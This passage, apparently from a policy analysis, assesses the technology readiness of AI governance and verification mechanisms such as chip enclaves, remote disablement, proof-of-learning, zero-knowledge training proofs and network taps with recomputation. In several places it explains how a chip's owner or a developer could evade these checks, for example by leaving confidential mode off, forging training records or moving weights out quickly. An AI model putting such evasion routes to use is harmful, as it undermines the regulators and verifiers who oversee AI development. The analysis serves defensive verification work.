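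Averaging the TRLs of a device's parts can mislead. Suppose one device has parts at levels 6 and 2, and another has both parts at level 4. Their means are equal. If we replace each level with the total cost of reaching it, the levels stay in the same order, but the means can differ. If levels 2, 4 and 6 cost 1, 3 and 20 million dollars, the first device has a mean of 10.5 million and the second a mean of 3 million. If they cost 1, 9 and 10 million, the means are 5.5 million and 9 million. Either device can therefore rank higher, depending on the numbers we assign to the levels. The minimum doesn't have this problem, because the first device's weaker part is behind both parts of the second under any numbering that keeps the order. Multiplying TRLs by integration levels has the same fault as averaging, and also mixes two different scales.

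The assessment tool *RAPAT® for Excel 365* gives a system the level of its lowest component. According to its help page, averaging the components' levels departs from what NASA intended and can cause confusion about how much work remains.

A defender of the system readiness level could reply that people routinely average ordinal scores, as schools do with grades, and often learn something from the result. The index also goes up when a part or a connection improves and nothing else changes, so a manager can use it to follow a single design over time.

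This is a fair reply, but the size of a rise is still not meaningful, and a manager who tried to maximise the index could spend money on the wrong part. In our example, taking the processor from level 6 to level 9 would raise the index from 0.25 to 0.32. Building the first working off-switch, at level 4, would raise it only to 0.29, although the device is useless without one. Publishing the five levels themselves seems better, because they take up hardly more space and show where the weak points are.

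### Variants with the same name

FlexHEG is also a family of designs. Besides the version with a separate processor in an enclosure, Petrie and colleagues mention four others:

- new firmware for existing AI chips, perhaps with an enclosure added later
- a secure processor built into the AI chip itself
- a bolt-on device that watches power use and other coarse signals
- controls in the network switches or ordinary processors that manage a group of AI chips

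The FlexHEG proposal expresses confidence that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", which is a weaker claim than confidence in any particular variant. It describes the firmware version as faster to build but less secure, and the bolt-on device would have access to too little information to enforce the more sophisticated rules. If the firmware version were ready first and its grade were applied to "FlexHEG" as a whole, a treaty negotiator might expect the tamper resistance that only a good enclosure provides.

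A prototype can cause the same confusion. The report mentions a demonstration model, then being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, that would not meet all the security requirements. If such a model worked on the bench, that would be reasonable evidence of level 4 for checking rules, but not evidence that the device could survive an attack by a state. A grade therefore has to specify the function as well as the device, since the same device can be at level 4 for one function and level 2 for another.

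Ansari often gives two ratings when a mechanism has variants, as he does for location verification. Limits on the connections between AI chips would stop people from joining the chips into large clusters. He rates these limits "speculative" when they are built into the chip and "near-term" when they apply to the surrounding infrastructure. These are different mechanisms that share a name, so a single rating would be wrong for at least one of them.

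### Grades for laws and institutions

Some of the graded measures are hardly technologies. Barnett and colleagues give High grades to espionage, protected channels for whistleblowers and limits on the open release of models, and Ansari rates export controls "currently deployable". NASA's tests make little sense for these measures because they involve building a breadboard, which can't be done for a whistleblower law.

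A High rating requires only that a mechanism face no technological hurdles. Barnett and colleagues observe that governments could use their existing tactics for espionage. That is surely true, but it does not show that a given intelligence agency could find out what a given laboratory is doing. Similarly, a government can set up a reporting channel without new technology and still receive no reports, if the people who know about a dangerous project are loyal to it or afraid.

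The grade for limits on open release depends on what we think they are supposed to achieve. To stop a company from publishing a new model's weights, a government needs a rule that the company obeys. But as Ansari notes, nobody can recall weights once they are public. A high grade is therefore sensible for preventing a future release, but far too generous for withdrawing a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

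Export controls have the best claim to a high grade because they have a record of use. The US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Ansari cites Haydn Belfield's assessment that the controls have been "mostly successful", despite some smuggling. He also writes that the controls do not themselves provide any way to verify who uses a chip after its sale or to detect its diversion. The legal ban on certain sales is plainly in operation. But if the object being graded is a system that keeps chips out of China, it also needs a way to find diverted chips, and the lowest-component rule would lower the grade to that part's level.

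A difference in what is being graded may explain a disagreement about chipmaking equipment. Barnett and colleagues grade controls on equipment and materials Medium, whereas Ansari rates equipment restrictions currently deployable. Ansari is referring to restrictions already in force on the lithography machines made by the Dutch firm ASML. The version Barnett and colleagues grade also covers materials such as silicon wafers, and is meant to help halt dangerous AI development. That is a much bigger task than the present restrictions are designed for, so a lower grade would be reasonable even if everyone agreed about the facts.

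Institutional readiness can also fall, whereas no later event can undo a gyroscope's successful use on a mission. The US requirement to report large training runs ended in January 2025, so developers no longer have to comply, though officials presumably still know how to run such a scheme. Export controls could weaken even if the law stays the same, because they work well only while a few companies make the most advanced chips. A grade for a law or an institution should therefore include a date.

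Policymakers can use a readiness grade for measures like these to see that nothing has to be invented first. This helps them distinguish measures that need research funding from those that need legislation. The grade does not show how well a measure will work. To judge that, it would be more useful to record whether the measure is in force, whether anyone has enforced it, and whether it has withstood attempts to evade it. Any device the measure relies on can have its own TRL.

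### Remote disablement and the politics of a grade

Remote disablement is the only mechanism that Ansari grades separately for engineering ("requires R&D") and politics ("speculative", because many states would reject foreign control over their chips).

Keeping the two grades apart has good precedents. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), by a group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, has separate dimensions for readiness and trust. *A Sociotechnical Readiness Level Framework for the Development of Advanced Nuclear Technologies* describes a "balanced" scale that treats market, regulatory, public and organisational readiness separately from the technology.

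Political acceptance fits less clearly on the same four steps. A technology leaves the "speculative" band through research and experiments, whereas an election or a new treaty could change the political grade suddenly. That grade also depends on who is involved. Ansari considers remote disablement well suited to enforcing an agreement between two states, but he thinks its political feasibility depends on whether they can share the authority to use it. One political grade cannot cover both shared control and control by one country.

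The two grades are also linked, because answering the political objection might require a different design. One proposal would allow a chip to be disabled only if several independent governments agreed. Ansari writes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. He rates the closest mechanism in his taxonomy, multiparty control of training runs, as speculative on technical grounds. No prototype exists, and its designers would have to decide what happens when one party doesn't respond. Petrie and colleagues are more optimistic about a related problem. They think a secure processor could require a set number of parties to approve each firmware update, using the kind of cryptographic signatures that already protect updates.

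If they are right, sharing the switch may add only a little engineering. But if sharing it is as hard as Ansari's rating for training runs suggests, "requires R&D" applies only to a version that many states would refuse, and the version they might accept is less ready.

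## Naming the environment and the adversary, with secure enclaves as the case

Two graders can agree on what they are grading but disagree about where it has to work. NASA's levels 5 and 6 require tests in a "relevant environment", probably the hardest of its terms to apply to AI governance. A spacecraft part has to withstand physical conditions such as heat and radiation, but a governance mechanism may have to keep working when its owner wants it to fail.

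The methods used to test parts for orbit are not much help against a hostile owner. Engineers can find out how cold a part will get in orbit, test it a little colder and count the difference as a safety margin. They can't identify a worst case for attacks in the same way, because an owner with more money or better engineers can always try something that the testers could not. Repeated tests are also less informative. A part that works a hundred times in the test chamber will probably work the next time, but a device that withstands a hundred attacks by one team may still fail against a second team that reads the first team's report and starts somewhere else.

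A grader therefore also has to name the adversary: who holds the hardware, what they would gain by cheating, how much skill, time and money they have, and what the verifier could find out afterwards. The answers can change the grade of the same secure enclave by six or seven levels.

### One chip in three settings

Ansari considers NVIDIA's enclaves the most relevant ones for AI governance because they are on the AI chip itself (the GPU), not only on the computer's main processor. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the attestation process on its current chips. The company fixes a signing key in each chip at the factory, and an NVIDIA service checks the chip's signed report before a confidential job starts. The main processor adds measurements of the virtual machine, the sealed-off software environment where the job will run. If everything matches known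 good values, the customer can release secrets such as the key that decrypts a model.

NVIDIA built its GPU enclaves for cloud customers who distrust the other tenants and the provider's own staff. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the attacks the enclaves should withstand, including software attacks and basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the connection between the main processor and the GPU. Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service are out of scope.

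For this customer, the enclave on a single H100 is fairly clearly at level 9. It is a finished product, and cloud providers already use it to protect tenants from one another. The two exclusions matter little here, because a tenant in another city cannot take the chip apart, and a provider that cuts off the power delays the customer's work without exposing its secrets. The protection also slows the chip only slightly. When NVIDIA ran a large language model on its B300 system in fourteen configurations, confidential mode reduced the output per chip by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%.

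Now suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company has run a required safety test. The company is the prover, and it may own the chips. Denial of service now matters a great deal, because the operator has to switch confidential mode on before the job starts, and a company with something to hide can leave it off. A cloud customer who receives no attestation can withhold the data, but a regulator in that position cannot tell whether the chip is idle or doing forbidden work, and needs some other way to account for the chip.

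The enclave falls short of what the regulator needs in two further ways. First, NVIDIA's attestation is typically a single check at startup, which can show what software the company loaded but not what it went on to do. Somebody would have to write a program that runs the test, records the result and signs it, and both sides would have to accept that program. Second, confidential mode disables the chip's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Those counters are the easiest basis for a compute meter, so a regulator who wanted both a meter and an enclave could not simply combine the existing features. NVIDIA offers a development mode that leaves the counters on, but it exposes the same information to attackers.

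Level 4 seems about right for this use. The hardware works, and Ansari cites research designs, such as Duddu and colleagues' Laminator, that tie a model's output to the model and input that produced it. But he reports no trial in which a company tried to deceive the verifier, and level 5 should require one. Such a trial looks feasible. In his April paper, Ansari expects commercial opponents to tamper mostly with firmware and workloads rather than the silicon, and he thinks signed firmware and similar techniques can in principle stop them. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider holds the hardware, which makes the setting even closer to the one NVIDIA designed for.

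A state checking a rival faces an opponent that owns the building and the chips, and has laboratories for taking chips apart. NVIDIA excludes such sophisticated attacks, so the enclave's commercial record is almost no evidence of how well it would resist them. Both states would also have to trust NVIDIA, which installs the keys, signs the firmware and runs the service that checks the reports. China would have to rely on an American company to verify an American promise, and when the United States verified a Chinese one, China might suspect that the chips were reporting more than the two sides had agreed.

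An enclave's level for treaty verification depends on whether resistance to tampering by its owner is treated as part of its function or only as part of its environment. It is better treated as part of the critical function, because a signed report is of little use to a rival if the owner can falsify it. NASA expects experiments to support the critical function at level 3, so today's enclaves are at level 2, or perhaps 3 if we count work on tamper-resistant enclosures for other processors. If resistance were treated only as part of the environment, enclaves could be rated level 4, since they work on a bench where nobody is attacking them.

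Ansari's April ratings make more sense when each is matched to one of these opponents. He reasonably rated remote attestation as near-term where it builds on commercial enclaves and as "requires R&D" where it has to resist a state with physical access. He also rated the use of enclaves to prove facts about a workload as "requires R&D" at "governance-grade". If "governance-grade" again means resistance to a state, that rating is fair for a treaty but too low for a regulator checking an ordinary company.

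### A grade that was out of date when published

The April grade for proving facts about workloads also rested on a limit of scale. Ansari wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, and concluded that enclaves were better suited to tasks on a single GPU. His source was Petrie and colleagues' report of 2024. By August 2025, nearly eight months before Ansari's paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur were describing two ways to use several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine:

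- On Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, a machine can use eight GPUs together. Traffic between the GPUs and the main processor is encrypted, but traffic from one GPU to another is not.
- On the newer Blackwell chips, a machine can use up to eight GPUs, and the links between them are encrypted too.

NVIDIA lists the Hopper mode in its release notes as available with Intel and AMD processors. In its announcement of general availability, the company also said it had extended attestation to the switches connecting the eight GPUs.

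Ansari's rule was to grade the most advanced state in the published literature, and he seems to have applied it more to research papers than to manufacturers' manuals. Papers on AI governance take months to write and then cite one another, so they can easily keep repeating a once-true statement about a product after the product has changed.

Correcting the error would probably not change the grade for a full training run. A run on 10,000 chips would need 1,250 groups of eight, and protection inside each group does not show how the groups worked together. *Confidential AI Solutions*, published by the manufacturer NVIDIA, claims that the Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, but the same run would still need 139 racks.

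The correction matters much more for safety tests. The model in NVIDIA's speed test has 397 billion parameters and needs about 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model doesn't fit on one chip but fits on eight. A regulator who read in April 2026 that enclaves were limited to one chip might have given up on attested tests of large models, although the hardware for them was already on sale.

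A grader can also make the opposite mistake and credit a product with features that customers cannot use yet. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user reported that the links between GPUs did not appear in an eight-GPU confidential machine. A reply, apparently from NVIDIA staff, said that encrypted links on the B200, a Blackwell chip, would come in a later release. A user then confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with driver version 590. The chips had the encryption hardware before that release, but customers could not use it in this mode, so a grade for such a product should give the driver version as well as the chip.

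Dating the evidence helps too. Ansari's September paper relies on copies of vendors' documentation from 22 May 2026, so readers can see that the documentation was nearly four months old at publication. They can also see that some of the evidence will soon be out of date. Ansari rates reports on what a model can do as currently deployable, partly because OpenAI offers a platform for testing this, and he notes that OpenAI plans to close the platform on 30 November 2026.

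A level can also fall when attackers find new methods. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated the guarantees of commercial enclaves. Unlike a gyroscope's flight record, an enclave's level is a claim about what it can withstand, and a new attack becomes part of the environment for every copy already in use. The level should then drop for any adversary who could carry out the attack, but it may stay at 9 for a remote tenant without physical access.

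Repairing an enclave does not always restore its earlier readiness level. Software updates can fix some faults, but Ansari reports that the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, warns that replacing an obsolete cryptographic method built into hardware requires new hardware. New chips might then return to level 9 while thousands of older ones stay lower. Governments that plan to rely on an enclave for ten years should probably ask who would replace the older chips.

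### Three tiers of capability and four roles

In April, Ansari sorted opponents into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. In September, he kept three tiers of capability (low, medium and high) and combined them with four roles. The developer trains a model, the deployer runs it for others, the user sends it requests, and the fine-tuner retrains it. For each of the twelve combinations, he rated each of his twenty inference-time mechanisms as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable.

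The roles are an improvement because opponents with the same resources can do very different things. If a filter blocks dangerous outputs, for example, a user can only try to word a request so that the filter misses the answer. A deployer who runs the model on their own machines can turn the filter off, and a fine-tuner can retrain the model so that its outputs no longer trigger the filter.

The table counts how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rates adequate against each opponent.

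| Capability | Developer | Deployer | User | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Medium | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms build on commercial technology, but none is adequate against a high-capability deployer, such as a state. Three are partially adequate: enclave attestation, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and limits on how many requests a customer may send. The other seventeen are inadequate, most of them because they depend on a platform's operator to count, filter or block requests honestly, and a state can run the model on its own platform.

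The numbers for developers and fine-tuners are low partly for a different reason. Of the 120 ratings in those two columns, 74 are "not applicable", because developers and fine-tuners do most of their work before anyone uses the model, and mechanisms that operate during use were never meant to stop them.

Ansari also names some opponents in the grades themselves, rating output filtering as currently deployable against users and cooperative deployers but inadequate against a fine-tuner of medium or high capability. This is much more useful to a legislator than "currently deployable" alone.

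The ratings for enclave attestation are hard to accept, though. Ansari rates it partial against a low-capability deployer, adequate against a medium-capability one, and partial again against a high-capability one, but a deployer with more resources can normally do everything a weaker one can. He doesn't explain the pattern, which also appears in the enclave's ratings against fine-tuners. If we lower the medium rating to match the low one, only the signatures on tool use remain adequate against a medium-capability deployer. Ansari's argument that cryptography provides the only adequate protection beyond the lowest tier would then rest on that one mechanism.

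Even the "partial" rating against a state may be too high, and Ansari's own conservative rule would support "inadequate". He rated enclave attestation as though AI companies already offered it with their models, although none of his four vendors does. He explains that a state might compromise the manufacturer's keys or its attestation service. He does not mention in that explanation that NVIDIA's design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, which a state that owns the chips could carry out without compromising the manufacturer.

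The only "adequate" rating against a high-capability fine-tuner is also doubtful. It is for reports on what a model can do, on the reasoning that a test would reveal the retraining. But the company writes these reports itself, and it could skip the test or submit a different model. Ansari acknowledges this and marks the rating for reconsideration.

Because he published all 240 ratings instead of a single grade for each mechanism, readers can see these faults and challenge one rating without rejecting the rest.

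### Scales that grade resistance

For decades, security engineers have graded products by the attacks they withstand. FIPS 140, the US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels. Level 1 requires no special physical protection. From level 2 up, tampering must leave visible evidence. A level 3 device must also respond to some intrusions, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens a cover, and a level 4 device must detect intrusion from any direction. The levels do not measure maturity, so a level 1 device can be a finished product with millions of users. A validation normally stays active for only five years, which is sensible because security grades can fall.

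Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, comes closer to naming the adversary. Evaluators estimate the "attack potential" an attack requires, based on the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access and equipment it takes. The product must then resist attackers up to a stated potential, from basic to high.

The owner of an AI chip can keep it for years, while a thief may get only a few minutes alone with a payment terminal. Because of this difference in access, the same attack may require high attack potential from the thief but only moderate potential from the owner. Each certificate also depends on stated assumptions, which may include that the device is kept in a guarded room. If the chip's owner employs the guards, the certificate gives the verifier little assurance.

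Neither scheme can replace readiness levels, because a device can resist every attack and still not do anything a regulator needs. Either would work better as a second part of the grade, alongside the readiness level. Two graders could test whether "Level 6 against an owner with moderate attack potential" was true more easily than they could test "near-term".

Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole companies. Its four assurance levels range from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to detect active deception. The highest level, which they judge not yet feasible, also uses hardware attestation. An enclave would then be one of several sources of evidence, so auditors might catch a company that had defeated the enclave but left traces elsewhere.

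The destructive tests at that level fit Ansari's view that treaty hardware need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as in the IAEA's nuclear inspections. He argues that even a state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one by one. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips, and inspectors examine 50 at random with a method that always detects tampering. If the state had to alter 1,000 chips to hide a forbidden training run, the inspectors would miss all of them about 0.5% of the time. If it had to alter only ten, they would miss all of them about 95% of the time. Ansari's argument is therefore strong for a meter on every chip but much weaker for a safety test that runs on a single group of eight chips.

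Nuclear inspectors have worked for longer than anyone in AI on equipment that two sides must both trust. A detector that measures a warhead could reveal secrets about its design, so the host country needs to know that the detector reports only the agreed result. The inspectors need to know that the host has not rigged it. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspectors' check authentication, and the equipment has to pass both. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on detectors with an "information barrier", which kept the measurements inside the device and showed only whether the object had passed. An enclave that signs a test result without revealing the model's weights would serve much the same purpose.

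Both sides can trust such a device more easily if they design it together and keep it simple enough for each to understand. They can also build a batch of identical units, from which the inspectors choose one at random to use and others to take apart. The inspectors should discover the rigging if the host has rigged every unit, and if it has rigged one in ten, the unit in use has only a one in ten chance of being rigged. Seals then show whether anyone has opened the device between visits.

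A commercial GPU would struggle to qualify in this way. The H100's design is proprietary and too complex for inspectors to check completely by taking one apart. Petrie and colleagues' proposal for a separate secure processor looks more promising because the part both sides have to examine could be much smaller. They recommend building it from open designs such as OpenTitan, which engineers from either country could study before anyone made a chip.

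## Matching evidence to a level, with training attestation as the case

Once a grader has fixed the object, the environment and the adversary, the level should follow from the evidence. This step also leaves room for judgement, so organisations that fund unproven technology use a readiness assessment, a documented procedure in which reviewers examine the evidence and assign a level. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) describes such a procedure in detail. NASA has its own best-practice guide (Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2020), and Leete, Romero and colleagues report in *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions* that the agency assessed fourteen science instruments on its scale.

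Training attestation is a useful case because researchers have published many designs for it but few experiments, and one firm has announced a pilot that readers could easily mistake for a result.

### How a formal assessment works

Under GAO's procedure, an assessment starts with a written plan that sets out who will use the result, which definitions of the levels apply, and how much evidence is enough. For example, the plan specifies whether reviewers must watch a test or can rely on a written record, and how many repetitions they need. Agreeing on this before anyone sees the results is important because a team that likes a technology can usually find a definition that the results meet.

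The next step is to list the critical technologies, which are those the system needs to meet its requirements and that are either new or used in a new way. Familiar parts are easy to leave out. In 2015 the US Navy assessed its $126 billion programme for twelve missile submarines without listing several technologies as critical, and GAO concluded that the assessment understated the technical risk.

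Training attestation raises the same problem. Some designs copy the traffic on a data centre's cables, which is routine elsewhere. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for instance, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But an exchange wants an accurate record, whereas a data centre's owner may want some traffic left out. This is a new use, so the copying device belongs on the list even though similar products are at level 9.

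The reviewers also need performance targets to decide whether a test succeeded. Performance is adequate if the device did what the target required, and the evidence is sufficient if enough repetitions gave the same result. For information technology, GAO counts the nature of the adversary and the methods of attack as part of the test environment, so a test report should describe them.

GAO recommends a team of three to five experts from outside the programme who have experience judging maturity. If such people are scarce, a separate board can review the team's work instead. Training attestation would probably need the board, because the field is small and the same names recur on its papers.

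The team may also decline to assign a level if the tests were too unrealistic or the results inconclusive. If it assigns one, it must cite the evidence by chapter or page in its report, and anyone who disagrees can attach a dissent with their own evidence. GAO's experts expect a level to stay valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. A level assigned in October 2026 would therefore need reassessment by April 2027 at the latest.

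The table condenses GAO's list of evidence for levels 2 to 7 and suggests what each could mean for training attestation.

| Level | Evidence, condensed from GAO | A possible equivalent for training attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Publications that outline the application and analyse it | A paper on how a verifier would check a training run |
| 3 | Laboratory measurements of the critical functions, compared with predictions | A check that tells honest training steps from forged ones |
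| 4 | Results from a laboratory-scale breadboard, or a stand-alone prototype that processes representative data | The parts joined on one rack, checking a short run of a real language model |
| 5 | Results from a simulated operational environment, with an account of how it differs from the real one | The same rack, operated by a team that is trying to hide forbidden training |
| 6 | Laboratory results from a near-final prototype, including its security interfaces | A near-final system on a cluster of realistic size, against the same kind of team |
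| 7 | Results from a prototype in the operational environment | A developer's own training run, checked by an actual verifier |

GAO lists different evidence for hardware and software. At level 5, the software list consists mostly of documents, such as an architecture diagram and a plan for building the laboratory set-up. A project could supply all of these documents without testing anything. The hardware list requires test results, so it is the better guide for a mechanism that combines hardware and software.

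### Proof-of-learning and training transcripts

Most early work on training attestation was about whether the developer trained the model as declared, not whether the same chips also did other training in secret.

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021. As with a training transcript, the verifier repeats the training between two saved states of the model and compares the results. The match is rarely exact, because chips round their results and can add the same numbers in a different order each time, so the verifier must accept small differences. Jia and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers. Other researchers later showed how to forge a record that passes the check using less computation than honest training.

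Level 3 is reasonable for proof-of-learning if the developer is honest and the verifier only wants to catch mistakes. If the developer might forge a proof, it is at level 2, because the critical function then includes resisting forgery and the experiments showed that forgery can succeed.

Shavit's 2023 proposal for training transcripts applies the same idea to rules on large training runs. It explains what developers, chips and inspectors would each have to do, but it is a design, so it is also at level 2.

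More recent work still requires choosing how large a difference to accept. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that divides fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, into blocks. A client repeats chosen blocks inside a secure enclave. If the hashes (short fingerprints that change if the data does) match, nobody has altered the record. If the recomputed numbers also agree with the recorded ones within a set threshold, the client accepts the computation. A loose threshold lets a forger hide changes, while a tight one makes the client reject honest work.

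### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the secret inputs. The verifier would not need to see the weights, repeat the training or trust the developer's chips.

The main drawback is how long a proof takes to create. One published system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. That covers only inference, whereas training also involves calculating and applying a change to each weight.

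*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reviews attempts to prove training itself. An earlier system, zkDL, handled image networks with tens of millions of parameters. VeriLoRA proved one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning, on models of up to 13 billion parameters, in about 250 seconds on an A100. At that rate, one A100 could prove 300 steps in about 21 hours, which seems practical for spot checks on fine-tuning.

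These experiments support level 3. The systems prove the critical function in the laboratory, but for a slightly different computation from the one AI chips carry out. They convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic, in which sums are exact, whereas the chips use floating-point numbers and round as they go. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this substitution acceptable for inference but not for training, where the verifier wants to know that particular operations took place.

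Their own design would prove the floating-point operations directly, in four stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model.
2. During training, the chips publish hashes of their intermediate results, and devices on the network hash the traffic between servers.
3. The verifier challenges a step. The developer loads the stored weights and repeats the step on its own chips.
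4. A program then proves that the repeated results match the published hashes and that a random sample of the operations is correct.

Without the traffic hashes, the developer could invent a consistent record of training that never happened, because it produces all the other evidence.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report overheads for two parts of this design. The developer has to make training deterministic, so that repeating a step gives exactly the same numbers. This slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight H100s. Hashing the intermediate results adds another 1.6% to 3.3% with their present code, though they expect better code to reduce this to between 0.5% and 1.5%.

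They use the lower, expected figures to estimate a total of about 2% to 10% for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. With the present hashing code, the total would be about 3% to 12%. Both estimates assume that a result from eight chips will hold on 16,384. It may not, because large runs often split single layers of the model across the chips in a server, and the available deterministic settings for traffic between those chips reduce its bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom code to avoid this loss.

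The estimate also leaves out the cost of creating the proofs, which they treat separately. The "2% to 10%" figure is therefore not directly comparable with an older estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

The highest level for this design is 2, because no experiment has yet proved a floating-point training step in this way. The overhead measurements concern only the preparations for a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. They defer work on reinforcement learning and on models that activate only some of their parts at a time, although much of today's frontier training uses one or both.

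### Network taps with recomputation

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a verification system for rival states that combines taps with recomputation. The taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips and send the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the traffic itself.

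Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer must put the matching data into a sealed computing room on its own site. Computers supplied by each side, and preferably also by a third party, repeat the declared work there and compare their answers. A verdict leaves the room only if the answers agree. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, which avoids the main weakness of using commercial enclaves in a treaty.

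Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the paper a working draft and invites engineers to point out its mistakes. He is also careful to record what exists:

- Optical splitters and devices that capture traffic are commercial products.
- Researchers have designed fast hashing circuits, but he knows of no commercial product that uses them for this purpose.
- An "active warden" removes hidden messages from the timing and headers of network traffic. A group at Rice University built one from a programmable switch, but nobody has built the fixed-circuit version that a treaty would probably need.
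- The sealed room with computers from rival parties is a design, although engineers have built simpler devices on similar principles.
- The defences against smuggling data out by radio or through power cables still need a hardware demonstration.

Recomputation has the best evidence. Cankaya has written software that exactly reproduces an AI chip's rounding and demonstrated it on Qwen3 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. An exact match removes the need to choose a threshold. He did not optimise the software for speed, and he leaves open how much slowdown would be tolerable. Level 3 is fair for exact recomputation of inference, and perhaps level 4 if we accept a model of this size as representative.

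The whole system is at level 2 because several essential parts have been described but not built. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody can measure the actual cost until someone builds the system.

Training is harder to monitor with network taps than inference is. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model by itself, so only requests, answers and files have to cross the tapped cables. In a large training run, all the chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster or read the much faster links inside it. Engineers do not yet know whether passive splitters work on those links under realistic conditions.

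Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design the tapping device in more detail, but had not built it when the paper came out in April. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a modest amount for parts.

The device would sit on the links between the data centre and the outside world and have to handle at least one link of 100 gigabits a second. As *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges, taps in this position do not directly prevent secret workloads, but they make it harder to get the results out. A developer could train a forbidden model inside the cluster, and the taps would have nothing to record until the weights left. The weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes and could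 cross one such link in just over a minute, which would leave little time to notice.

### The announced pilot

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is trying to combine some of these parts. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is "creating a pilot recomputation system" with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It will compare outputs using DiFR, a published statistical method for checking inference when the numbers do not match exactly.

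This is an announcement, and Amodo gives no results. If the rack works and catches planted cheating, it will be good evidence of level 4 for taps with recomputation, at least for inference, but it would not show that the method works for training. Researchers at a workshop in May 2026 also used inference as their test case. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that recomputes a model's outputs, while *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists assurance of training as a direction for future research.

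Amodo also describes Lucid as already operating its testbed of H100 servers, with a government-funded red team (hired attackers) that controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. This is a good arrangement for producing evidence at level 5, because the attackers do not answer to the company whose mechanism they are testing. But that evidence requires test results as well as an operating testbed.

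*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) does use Amodo's sensors to measure the electric current that an H200 draws. Those measurements concern a different mechanism, which infers what a chip is doing from its power use. A grader should not count them as evidence for taps or recomputation just because the same firm supplied the hardware.

The table gives the highest level that the evidence supports for each approach, and the test that would justify the next one.

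| Approach | Largest relevant result | Highest level | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Small image classifiers | 3 with an honest developer, 2 against a forger | A version that rejects the published forgeries and still accepts honest training |
| Training transcripts | None, a paper design | 2 | Recomputation of sampled segments from a small language model's training, some of them forged |
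| Fixed-point zero-knowledge proofs | One fine-tuning step, 13 billion parameters, about 250 seconds | 3 | Sampled proofs across a complete fine-tuning run, tied to what the chips computed |
| Floating-point zero-knowledge proofs of pre-training | Overhead of preparations, 7 billion parameters on eight H100s | 2 | A proof of one real training step, with its cost and an attempt to forge it |
| Exact recomputation of inference | One model, 4 billion parameters | 3, perhaps 4 | A tap and a recomputing server joined on one rack, with planted cheating |
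| Taps with recomputation for training | None | 2 | A small training job on several servers, with sampled traffic that recomputation reproduces exactly |

### Working out a performance target

Repeating a whole training run would take about as much compute as the run itself, so in practical designs the verifier checks only a sample. A performance target then has to specify how much forgery the verifier should be able to catch, and how reliably.

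Suppose the developer has forged a fraction *f* of the training segments, and the verifier recomputes *k* segments chosen at random. Each check misses the forgery with probability 1 − *f*, so all *k* checks miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one forged segment is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the segments are forged and the verifier checks 300, the chance that at least one of those checked is forged is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. As Cankaya points out, the same number of checks gives about the same confidence for a large amount of computing as for a small one, which makes sampling very attractive for frontier models.

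The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The developer cannot predict the sample.** The verifier must choose the segments after the developer has committed to the record, or the developer will forge only the segments that nobody will check.
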